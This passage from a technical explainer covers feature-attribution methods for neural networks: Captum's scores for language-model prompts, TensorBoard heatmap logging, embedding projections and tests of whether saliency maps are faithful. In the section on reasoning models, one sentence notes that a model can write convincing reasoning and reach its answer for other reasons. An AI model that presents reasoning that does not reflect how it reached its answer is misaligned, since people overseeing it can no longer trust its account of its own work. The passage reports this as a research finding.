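The scores for "Dave" and "His" also need careful interpretation. Miglani and colleagues point to a potential gender bias, since both features score positively for golf and negatively for cooking. But the code replaces them either with "Sarah" and "Her" or with "John" and "His", so the scores mix the effect of changing gender with the effect of changing one man's name to another. Using only women's names as replacements would test for gender bias more directly.

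Separate slots can also produce odd prompts, such as one that puts Palm Coast in Washington. The tutorial avoids this by grouping the city with the state and the name with the pronoun, so each pair changes together and gets one score. Captum computes the score for "hiking" as if the model had already written "playing golf", because it keeps the earlier part of the target string fixed.

### When examples lower confidence

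People often put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what to do. Miglani and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how four such examples affected the answer "Positive" for a favourable film review, compared with a prompt without examples.

| Example in the prompt | Its label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The film was ok, but the actors weren't great | Negative | −0.041 |
| Loved it, an amazing story | Positive | −0.275 |
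| Total waste of time | Negative | −0.209 |
| Won't recommend | Negative | −0.040 |

All four examples lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer, and the only positive example lowered it most. The scores add up to −0.565, so together the examples multiplied the probability of "Positive" by about 0.57. Three of the four labels are negative, which might have made "Negative" more likely, but this does not explain why the positive example lowered confidence most.

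The prompt's wording may account for some of the effect. The code adds the heading "Here are some examples" whenever at least one example is present, and Shapley values split the heading's effect equally among the four examples. If the heading alone lowered the log probability by 0.16, each example would get −0.04 from it, which is the entire score of each of the two weakest examples. The result also comes from only one review and one set of examples. It's a reason to check a prompt's examples, but it doesn't show that examples generally do harm.

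### Gradients through embeddings

For text models, including language models, Captum applies gradient methods to the embeddings and adds up the scores within each one. If an embedding has three numbers with scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the token's score is 0.2. Adding preserves completeness and the sign, but a token with large opposing scores can get a total near zero. Using the Euclidean norm of the scores instead, here 0.65, would avoid this cancellation but lose the sign.

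The path from a baseline embedding to a real one also passes through lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word, so the gradients along it may describe inputs the model never receives. In the tutorial's example, integrated gradients ranks "lives" as the most important token in the prompt about Dave. The tutorial doesn't show whether this ranking reflects the model or the method. Ablating "lives" would be a simple check.

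The tutorial still describes integrated gradients as the only gradient method that works with language models. But version 0.8.0 added two others, according to the release notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms: `LayerGradientXActivation`, which multiplies each embedding by its gradient, and `LayerGradientShap`. In the tutorial, gradient methods accept only tokens as features, so a user who wants a score for "Palm Coast" must add up the scores of its tokens.

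### Scores per token and the cost of long prompts

For most methods, Captum can draw a grid with the prompt's features along the top and the generated tokens down the side. LIME and Kernel SHAP are exceptions because, according to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, they return scores only for the target string as a whole. A user who wants to know which part of the prompt led to a single word, such as "hiking", needs ablation, one of the two other Shapley methods or a gradient method.

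Methods that alter the input need many model runs when the prompt is long. Ablating each token of a 2,000-token prompt takes 2,000 altered prompts, and sampling 25 orders for Shapley values takes 50,000. The model must process each one to compute the probability of the target string. *AtMan* puts the number of runs for LIME and SHAP at several hundred thousand and describes both methods as impractical for large language models. Dividing the prompt into 20 paragraphs reduces the numbers to 20 and 500, but each paragraph then gets only one score.

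By default, Captum steps through the target string one token at a time, as the model does when generating text, and stores earlier results to avoid repeating work. Setting `forward_in_tokens=False` processes the prompt and target in one pass, which is faster but may change the scores slightly. Gradient methods don't need a run for each prompt token, but they take more compute as the answer gets longer. Scoring 100 generated tokens separately using integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 5,000 backward passes.

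### Whether the scores reflect the language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares attributions with the effects of direct changes inside GPT-2 Small. It scores internal values, not words in the prompt. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the hidden values of one layer as 32,768 numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable idea.

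Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from 116 of these numbers and used three attribution methods to explain its output. They then raised each number inside GPT-2 and measured how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". The table gives the rank correlation between the attributions and the measured shifts:

| Method | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
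|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the first two correlations for size were statistically significant, and both were weak. No method predicted the direction. The methods' results correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80), so similar heatmaps from several methods are poor evidence that the heatmaps are right.

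In another test, the team edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP scored 0.792 at identifying the internal values that had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.520, although the model's preference moved in the right direction in 77 per cent of cases.

The attributions describe the small classifier, while the interventions changed GPT-2, which may use the same values differently, so these results don't show that SHAP explained the classifier wrongly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch because people use such attributions to draw conclusions about the language model. They tested only one layer of a small, old model on one task.

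In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that attribution after training is unreliable because nothing in training prepares a model for it. An attribution should predict what happens when someone changes the input, and training should have covered the changed inputs. Gradients may not predict the effect of removing a word, and inputs with blanks or random tokens may be unlike anything in the training data. Their argument draws on earlier research and applies less to carefully chosen replacements, since a sentence about a lawyer in Seattle is ordinary text.

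Their alternative, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens during training, so inputs with masked tokens resemble its training data. But its input scores come from masking one token at a time, so redundant clues can still score zero. They report that its benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Researchers also lack an agreed test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that different measures rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

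### Models that reason before they answer

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder to choose the target string. Suppose a prompt says that a box holds 12 eggs and asks how many are in three boxes. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then answers "36". If a user attributes only the final "36" to the prompt and keeps the reasoning fixed, changing 12 to 10 in the prompt may barely affect the probability of "36", because the model can copy it from the reasoning. The heatmap would then leave "12" nearly blank, even though the answer depends on it.

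If the model wrote new reasoning for each altered prompt, the answer would change to 30, which would reveal the dependence. But this takes much more computation, and the reasoning can vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Including the reasoning in the target string takes less computation, but then the scores also reflect the wording of the reasoning, which may be hundreds of times as long as the answer in tokens. If the user gives no target, Captum generates only 25 tokens by default, so its map may cover just the opening of the reasoning.

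Another option is to score each step and link the scores. If "12" accounts for 0.5 of the "36" in the reasoning, and that "36" accounts for 0.9 of the answer, the indirect share of "12" in the answer is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds such graphs on top of five existing attribution methods. To test them, it deletes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the probability of the original output falls. The graphs did better than the existing methods in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets and in all 40 on mathematics problems. The 80 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same examples and models, and doing better than the existing methods doesn't show that the graphs are accurate.

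A user can also treat each sentence of the reasoning as a feature and ablate it. If deleting "3 × 12 = 36" makes the answer less probable, the answer depended on that text. If the probability stays the same, the model may have reached the answer from the prompt alone, or another sentence may contain the same information. In either case, a heatmap over the text cannot show whether the model performed the calculation that the sentence describes. Madsen and colleagues note that a model can write convincing reasoning and reach its answer for other reasons.

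## TensorBoard: recording and displaying a model's behaviour

TensorBoard shows how a network changes while it trains, whereas a heatmap describes the network at one moment, usually after training has finished. Google built TensorBoard for TensorFlow, its toolkit for neural networks, but PyTorch programs can use it too.

The training program and TensorBoard communicate only through files on disk. In PyTorch, the training program creates a `SummaryWriter`, which appends records to an *event file*. Each record holds a value, a tag such as `Loss/train`, and a step number that shows when in training the value was recorded. TensorBoard reads the event files and displays their contents on a web page, which by default the user can open only on their own computer.

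```python
from torch.utils.tensorboard import SummaryWriter

writer = SummaryWriter("runs/first_try")
writer.add_scalar("Loss/train", 0.31, 5)
writer.close()
```

This code records a loss of 0.31 at step 5, and the command `tensorboard --logdir=runs` starts the web page. TensorBoard treats every folder that contains event files as a separate *run* and can draw several runs on one chart.

According to PyTorch's *torch.utils.tensorboard* (2019), the writer keeps up to ten records in a queue and by default saves them every two minutes, so that recording doesn't slow down training. Calling `flush` saves them immediately. If training crashes at step 1,200 and restarts from a checkpoint saved at step 1,000, setting `purge_step=1000` hides the old records from step 1,000 onwards.

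Each training run needs its own folder. According to its README, TensorBoard normally reads a folder's event files in timestamp order and never goes back to an earlier one, so if two programs write to the same folder, some of their results may never appear.

### What each dashboard shows

| Dashboard | PyTorch function | What it draws | What a user can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalars | `add_scalar` | One number against the step, with a line for each run | Whether the network is still improving |
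| Histograms | `add_histogram` | The spread of many numbers at each step | Whether a layer's weights or gradients are changing as expected |
| Graphs | `add_graph` | The layers and their connections | Whether the programmer connected the network correctly |
| Images | `add_image`, `add_figure` | Any picture the program sends | Depends on the picture |
| Embedding projector | `add_embedding` | One point for each example | Which examples the network represents similarly |

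The scalar charts are the most widely useful. In TensorFlow's *Get started with TensorBoard*, a small network learns to recognise handwritten digits over five passes through the training data, called epochs. Its loss on the training images falls from 0.222 to 0.043, but its loss on images kept out of training falls only from 0.102 to 0.062. If the curve for the kept-out images started to rise while the training curve kept falling, the network would probably be memorising its training images.

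The histogram dashboard stacks one histogram per step, with the oldest at the back. If a layer's gradients shrink to a narrow spike at zero, its weights have almost stopped changing. The distributions dashboard draws the same data as nine lines, from the minimum through the median to the maximum.

The graph shows which layers feed into which others, but not which connections mattered for a particular photograph. None of these dashboards computes an attribution, and TensorBoard can't derive one from the loss curves or histograms, because that requires the network and an input. The training program has to compute it.

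### Training gradients and saliency maps

People often record histograms of gradients, which are easy to confuse with the gradients in a saliency map. If L is the loss, F the target output, w a weight and x an input feature, the two are:

- training gradient = ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss changes with a weight
- saliency = ∂F/∂x, the rate at which the output changes with a feature

Suppose a network computes F = 3·x1 + 0·x2, the input is (0.1, 5), and the correct answer is 1.3. The output is 0.3. With a loss of ½(F − 1.3)², the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 0.3 − 1.3 = −1.

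| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss for each weight | −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 | −1 × 5 = −5 |
| Gradient of the output for each feature | 3 | 0 |

The second weight has a much larger training gradient than the first, although x2 has no effect on the output. It is large because changing that weight would help correct the error. If the correct answer were 0.3, both training gradients would be zero, but the saliency scores would still be 3 and 0.

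A program can also send the saliency scores to `add_histogram`. The chart shows how many pixels had high scores but not where they were, so an image is needed to locate them.

### Logging a heatmap at every epoch

Captum can compute the map during training, and the writer can save it as an image. The code below does this after every epoch for the same few photographs. The names `net`, `train_one_epoch`, `fixed_photos`, `black` and `HORSE` stand for the user's own network, training function, photographs, baseline and class number.

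```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
from captum.attr import IntegratedGradients
from torch.utils.tensorboard import SummaryWriter

writer = SummaryWriter("runs/horses")
method = IntegratedGradients(net)
limit = 0.08                      # the same for every map

for epoch in range(1, 21):
    train_one_epoch(net)
    net.eval()
    for name, photo in fixed_photos.items():
        scores = method.attribute(photo, baselines=black, target=HORSE)
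        heat = scores.sum(dim=1)[0].detach().cpu().numpy()
        fig, ax = plt.subplots()
        drawing = ax.imshow(heat, cmap="bwr", vmin=-limit, vmax=limit)
        fig.colorbar(drawing)
        writer.add_figure(f"map/{name}", fig, epoch)
        writer.add_scalar(f"map_max/{name}", abs(heat).max(), epoch)
    net.train()
writer.close()
```

The function `add_figure` turns a drawing from Matplotlib, a plotting library, into an image, so the colour key is part of the picture. Here red means positive and blue means negative. `add_image` takes an array and adds no colour key. PyTorch's `add_image` examples use values from 0 to 1, so a user would first convert signed scores with (score / limit + 1) / 2, which puts zero at mid-grey.

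The photographs, baseline, target and method must stay the same throughout training. Otherwise a change in the map might come from one of them instead of from training. With six photographs and 50 steps of integrated gradients, 20 epochs need 6,000 forward and backward passes. If the training set had 60,000 photographs, the network would process 1.2 million training examples over those epochs, so the maps would add little computation.

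TensorBoard opens on the latest image for each tag, and a slider steps back through earlier epochs. To save memory, it loads only a random sample of the images under each tag. If the limit is 20 images and training runs for 100 epochs, about four in five maps would be missing, perhaps including the one where a change first appears. Starting TensorBoard with `--samples_per_plugin=images=100` raises the limit to 100. Putting the epoch in the tag, as in `map/horse1/epoch05`, also keeps every map and lets the user see several at once.

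### A classifier that learns a watermark

Suppose someone trains a network to tell horses from cows, and most of the horse photographs come from an agency that prints its name as a white watermark in one corner. The photographs kept out of training come from the same collection, so they have the watermark too. The accuracy curve rises smoothly because the network can recognise most of the horses by the watermark, and the loss and histograms also look normal.

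The maps could reveal the problem. This table gives invented scores for the strongest pixel on the horse and on the watermark in one photograph. It also gives each pixel's colour strength, first when the software divides each map by its own maximum, then when it divides every map by 0.08.

| Epoch | Horse score | Watermark score | Own maximum: horse, watermark | Fixed limit: horse, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
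| 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1, 0.5 | 0.03, 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1, 1 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.25, 1 | 0.25, 1 |

With separate scales, the map from epoch 1 shows a bright horse, although the network has learned almost nothing. The horse then seems to fade between epochs 10 and 20, but its score stays at 0.020. The watermark looks equally strong at epochs 5 and 20, even though its score grows eightfold between them. The fixed limit avoids all three errors.

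The fixed limit of 0.08 makes early maps nearly blank and clips any higher score, so the code also records each map's raw maximum as a scalar. A map with a maximum of 0.002 will look pale, and one with a maximum of 0.3 has been clipped. The user can't know the right limit before training but can estimate it from a short trial run. Saving the raw scores and drawing all the maps after training is better but slower.

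Class scores often grow as a network becomes more confident, and attributions can grow with them, so a watermark can look darker even if the network doesn't rely on it more than before. The ratio between the watermark's attribution and the horse's is more informative. Here the watermark's strongest pixel goes from half the horse's score to four times the horse's score.

The map doesn't prove that the network uses the watermark either, because a black baseline favours a white watermark over a dark horse. A direct test is to paint over the watermark with the surrounding colours and record the horse score for both versions of the photograph at every epoch. The user can also paste the watermark onto a photograph of a cow. If the horse score falls in the first test and rises in the second, the network almost certainly uses the watermark.

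These two tests give stronger evidence than the heatmap and take less work, but someone has to suspect the watermark before running them. The heatmap can raise that suspicion if at least one of the fixed photographs has the watermark. Logging the maps during training also shows roughly when the watermark began to dominate, in this case between epochs 5 and 10.

A user can compare the maps with the accuracy curve in the Time Series dashboard, which shows scalars, histograms and images together. According to TensorBoard's release notes, this dashboard became the default in version 2.10, and version 2.12 added a way to link a selected step across all its charts.

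### The embedding projector

A network internally converts each photograph into a list of perhaps 512 numbers. The embedding projector draws each list as a point in two or three dimensions and can show a thumbnail of the photograph there. In the watermark example, cows with the agency's watermark might appear among the horses. That would suggest the network represents the watermark, but not that the class score depends on it.

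No flat picture can preserve all the distances between lists of 512 numbers, so the projector offers several methods that preserve different things.

**PCA**, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the points vary most and projects the points onto them. If the variance along three directions is 10, 4 and 1, a plot of the first two keeps 14/15, or 93 per cent, of the total variance. PCA preserves the broad layout and never makes two points look farther apart than they are. But groups that differ only in the third direction will overlap in that plot.

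**t-SNE**, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. It converts the distance d_ij between points i and j into a probability that i would pick j as its neighbour:

p(j given i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The sum is over all the other points. The method then moves the points around the plot until the probabilities computed from their new positions match these probabilities as closely as possible.

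The software sets a separate width σ_i for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called *perplexity*. Suppose two clusters are far apart and identical except that one is ten times as wide. The widths σ_i in the larger cluster are also ten times as large, so the ratios d/σ and the probabilities are the same in both. The two clusters therefore appear about the same size on the plot.

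Distances between clusters are unreliable for another reason. Before the division by the sum, a point 10σ away gets a value of exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², and a point 100σ away gets exp(−5000). Both are practically zero, so they give t-SNE almost no information about which cluster should be farther away. At low perplexity, t-SNE can also produce clusters from random data.

**UMAP** (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close together. It also adjusts distances to the local density, so cluster sizes are no more trustworthy than in t-SNE. The gaps between clusters need the same caution.

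PCA is a better starting point for judging overall distances, while t-SNE and UMAP are better for finding groups of similar examples. A group that appears at several t-SNE perplexities is more credible than one that appears at only one. The projector also lists a selected point's nearest neighbours in the original space, which is a more direct check than the plot.

Two bug fixes in 2021 corrected the neighbour search that the projector uses for its t-SNE and UMAP plots, so plots from older versions may be wrong. The projector can colour points by a text label only if there are at most 50 different labels, so a user with ImageNet's 1,000 categories would have to merge them into larger groups.

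### The What-If Tool and its replacement

TensorBoard also accepts plugins, some of which do more than display recorded data. One of these, Google's What-If Tool, let a user change an example's values and see how the model's prediction changed. It could also find a *counterfactual*, the most similar example that received a different prediction. For instance, a user could compare a rejected loan application with the most similar accepted one. Other charts showed how a prediction varied with one feature, or how accuracy differed between groups of examples.

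Users could examine inputs with these functions, but the functions generally did not score every feature. The developers stopped supporting the tool, and in spring 2023 they redirected its plugin to the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) to avoid compatibility errors.

LIT is a separate program from Google that runs a model while the user explores its predictions. Unlike TensorBoard's standard dashboards, it can compute attributions itself. For text, its methods include gradient size, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, and it colours the words by their scores. It suits someone who wants to try new sentences on a finished model. Captum and TensorBoard make it easier to follow a fixed set of photographs through training.

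### Versions and maintenance

The newest TensorBoard release on PyPI in May 2026 was 2.20.0, published on 17 July 2025. According to NewReleases' *TensorBoard 2.20.0*, it added support for Python 3.13 and made few other changes. TensorBoard's version numbers normally follow TensorFlow's, but TensorFlow 2.21 came out on 6 March 2026 without a matching TensorBoard release. PyPI does have a TensorBoard test build numbered 2.21.0, from October 2025.

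*What's new in TensorFlow 2.21* (Kuppala and Witcher, 2026) says that the team will focus exclusively on security and bug fixes, dependency updates, and critical fixes from the community, and lists TensorBoard among the projects covered. Users can therefore expect repairs but probably no new dashboards. This matters little for heatmaps, because the image dashboard can already display any picture a program sends it.

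Installing TensorFlow may no longer install TensorBoard. CERN's package index doesn't list TensorBoard among the packages TensorFlow 2.21 requires, although CERN's *tensorflow cpu* lists it as a requirement for version 2.20. The command `pip install tensorboard` installs it separately. PyTorch users don't need TensorFlow for the standard dashboards, though the README describes projector support without TensorFlow as partial.

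Older tutorials may also recommend TensorBoard.dev, a free website for sharing results, which Google has closed. The `tensorboard dev` command now only prints an error. Users can share a series of heatmaps by sending the event files, which the recipient can open in their own copy of TensorBoard.

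## Tests of whether a map reflects the model

A heatmap is *faithful* if it reflects what the network does. People cannot judge this by looking at the map, because they compare it with the parts of the image they would have used themselves. For example, they expect a map for "beagle" to colour the dog. If the network had relied on the lawn, a faithful map would colour the lawn and look wrong to them, but they would accept a map from any procedure that happened to mark objects.

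An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found the edge detector's output strikingly similar to some attribution maps for Inception v3, an image classifier. They also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with random weights.

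### Randomising the network

The X-ray example suggests testing the maps by destroying what the network has learned and checking whether they change. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others intact. They used Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 stages, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

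In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the images of digits and clothes and trained new networks on them. These networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should differ between such a network and one trained on the correct labels.

The team compared maps using the rank correlation of their scores, both with their signs and as absolute values. For Inception v3, they added two measures of visual similarity: the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the maps, and a correlation based on the directions of edges.

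| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stays positive |

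Guided Grad-CAM also stayed the same with random weights. For integrated gradients and gradient times input on Inception v3, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, provided the maps kept their positive and negative signs. When only absolute values were used, the maps still looked like the originals, because both methods multiply by the pixel values and so the image itself shows in the map.

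Even an untrained convolutional network can act as an edge detector. Suppose a row of pixels is 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, and a filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its left neighbour. From the second pixel on, this gives 5, 5, −3, 1, 1, and ReLU sets the −3 to 0. If the score is the sum of these outputs after ReLU, its gradient is 1 for the second and fifth pixels, which lie inside the bright and dark areas, but 2 and −1 for the third and fourth, which lie on either side of the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a small network with one 3-by-3 filter.

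### Objections to the randomisation tests

The result of this test can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both correctly highlight it. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from complete ones. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that failing the test doesn't show that a method is generally insensitive to the weights. The network's architecture may be enough to produce a plausible map for that task.

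Yona and Greenfeld's result doesn't answer the other criticism of guided backpropagation, because they compared different networks. Nie and colleagues compared maps for different classes from the same network and found that they barely changed. A method can therefore respond to training and still be unable to explain why the network chose "beagle" over "grass".

The similarity measure is another problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that SSIM favours noise. One of the factors that SSIM multiplies together for each window is

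(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are the two maps and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two smooth maps with a covariance of 0.5 get 0.50, while two maps of unrelated noise get 0.005. Low similarity counts as success here, so a method that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would do extremely well. Plain gradients are noisy, which gives them an unearned advantage.

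Randomising from the output layer backwards also leaves the early layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, later layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 onwards, and maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still left a lake's surface and grass mostly blank. In ResNet-34, signals also bypass randomised layers through shortcuts, and randomising a single layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals. A map that changes little may therefore be correct.

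*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that the results also depend on how one draws the random weights. A fairer test would keep the signs, use images where trained and untrained networks should respond to different things, and record changes in the outputs as well as the maps.

If a method passes, its maps depend on the model's weights, unlike those of an edge detector. The method's maps may still depend on the weights in the wrong way.

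### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests check a map against the trained network. Deletion removes pixels in order of score, highest first, and plots the target output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

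The second output of the three-input network is 11.31 with all features present and 1 with none. Integrated gradients gives the features scores of (2.07, 0.44, 7.80), which ranks x1 above x2, while the gradient is (3, 6, 9), which ranks x2 above x1. The table shows the output after each step and the area under the curve, with the curve's total width set to 1.

| Test | Order | Start | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Area |
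|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | x3, x1, x2 (integrated gradients) | 11.31 | 4.20 | 1.44 | 1 | 3.93 |
| Deletion | x3, x2, x1 (gradient) | 11.31 | 4.20 | 3.75 | 1 | 4.70 |
| Insertion | x3, x1, x2 (integrated gradients) | 1 | 8.80 | 10.86 | 11.31 | 8.61 |
| Insertion | x3, x2, x1 (gradient) | 1 | 8.80 | 9.24 | 11.31 | 8.07 |

Integrated gradients does better than the gradient on both tests because they measure the effect of removing an input. The gradient is correct that a small rise in x2 raises the output twice as much as the same rise in x1, but x2 has such a low value that removing it changes the output little. The tests also use only the order of the scores, so a map with scores of 100, 2 and 1 does exactly as well as one with 3, 2 and 1.

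The replacement for the removed pixels can decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven types of map on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the network's attention calculations and so needs no replacement colour. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

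| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that includes the gradients of the class score. Its ranking relative to Grad-CAM reverses between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal means little. The comparison of HiResCAM with random removal is more informative, because HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random with black patches but is clearly better with attention masking. The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans, so the network's confidence probably collapsed regardless of which patches were blacked out. Poolpol and colleagues consider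 attention masking the most principled choice.

They also found that part of Grad-CAM's lead over plain attention came from having a target class. When they averaged its maps over the three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than attention rollout's 0.413. In malignant cases, most of the class-specific methods marked the lesion, but their scores differed widely. The network classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, and a ranking from one network and one dataset may not hold for others.

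A good deletion score supports a narrow claim: removing the highest-scoring parts, with this replacement, lowers this network's output faster than removing others would.

### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed retraining as a way to deal with unfamiliar images. Its method, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. This training makes the replaced pixels familiar to the new network. If it is much less accurate than a network trained on the original images, the removed pixels held information that the rest did not.

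The team used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of food) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. Removing 90 per cent at random cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered images being unlike those it was trained on, rather than from lost information.

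This table gives the accuracy in per cent after removing the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels and retraining. Lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
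| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad on gradients did no better, leaving accuracy at 83.14 per cent on Food 101. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, also applied to gradients, did far better than anything else.

The signs of the scores explain a little of this. Hooker and colleagues ranked the basic scores with their signs, so a pixel with strong evidence against the class came last. Squaring the scores first made the basic methods slightly better than random. They couldn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, but noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects. VarGrad's success is especially odd because it measures how unstable the gradient is rather than how large it is.

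The most serious objection is that retraining tests the data as well as the model. Suppose x1 is a signal plus noise, x2 is the same noise alone, and x3 is the signal minus the noise. A model that computes x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly, and deleting x2 ruins its output. But a new model retrained without x2 can compute (x1 + x3)/2, which also recovers the signal exactly. ROAR would then count x2 as unimportant because the other inputs make it redundant, even though the model being explained depends on it.

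Something similar probably happened in Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone. They took this as proof that retraining gives the correct result. But all 16 features shared a common source of noise, so the original model could have used the 12 to cancel it. In that case, the drop without retraining would have correctly shown that the model relied on them. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

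*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a dog, the hole is dog-shaped and the new network can recognise the dog from it. A very precise map may therefore get a poor score.

Smooth maps seem to have the opposite advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on small photographs in which Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than the paper's own, more detailed method. Once smoothed, the detailed maps scored as well as Grad-CAM. Smoothing can't add information about the network to a map, so the higher score must come from something else. One likely reason is that missing pixels can be guessed from similar neighbours unless a whole area is removed.

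ROAD (remove and debias) does not require retraining the network. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. For example, in a single row, two removed pixels between values of 0.3 and 0.9 would become 0.5 and 0.7 before the noise is added. Because ROAD tests the original network, it also avoids the objection about the data. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps.

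Good ROAR results therefore show that a method finds pixels whose information isn't available elsewhere in the image. ROAD, like deletion, tests the map against the original network, but it fills in the removed pixels less conspicuously.

### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Deletion ignores the sizes of the scores, but *infidelity* tests them. It measures how well the scores predict the change in the output when the input changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formula as

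infidelity = average of (φ·I − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

Here φ is the attribution and I is the perturbation, the amount subtracted from each feature. The product φ·I multiplies each feature's score by its perturbation and adds up the results. Scores from integrated gradients, ablation and Shapley values already account for the full change in a feature from its baseline value, so with these methods the predicted effect of removing a feature is its score.

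On the three-input network, integrated gradients predicts that removing x3 will make a difference of −5.199 in the first output. The actual difference is −3.822, so the squared error is (−5.199 + 3.822)² = 1.90. The predictions for removing x1 alone or x2 alone are exact. The table gives the average squared error for removing each feature alone, each pair, or all three at once.

| Method | One feature | Two features | All three |
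|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 |
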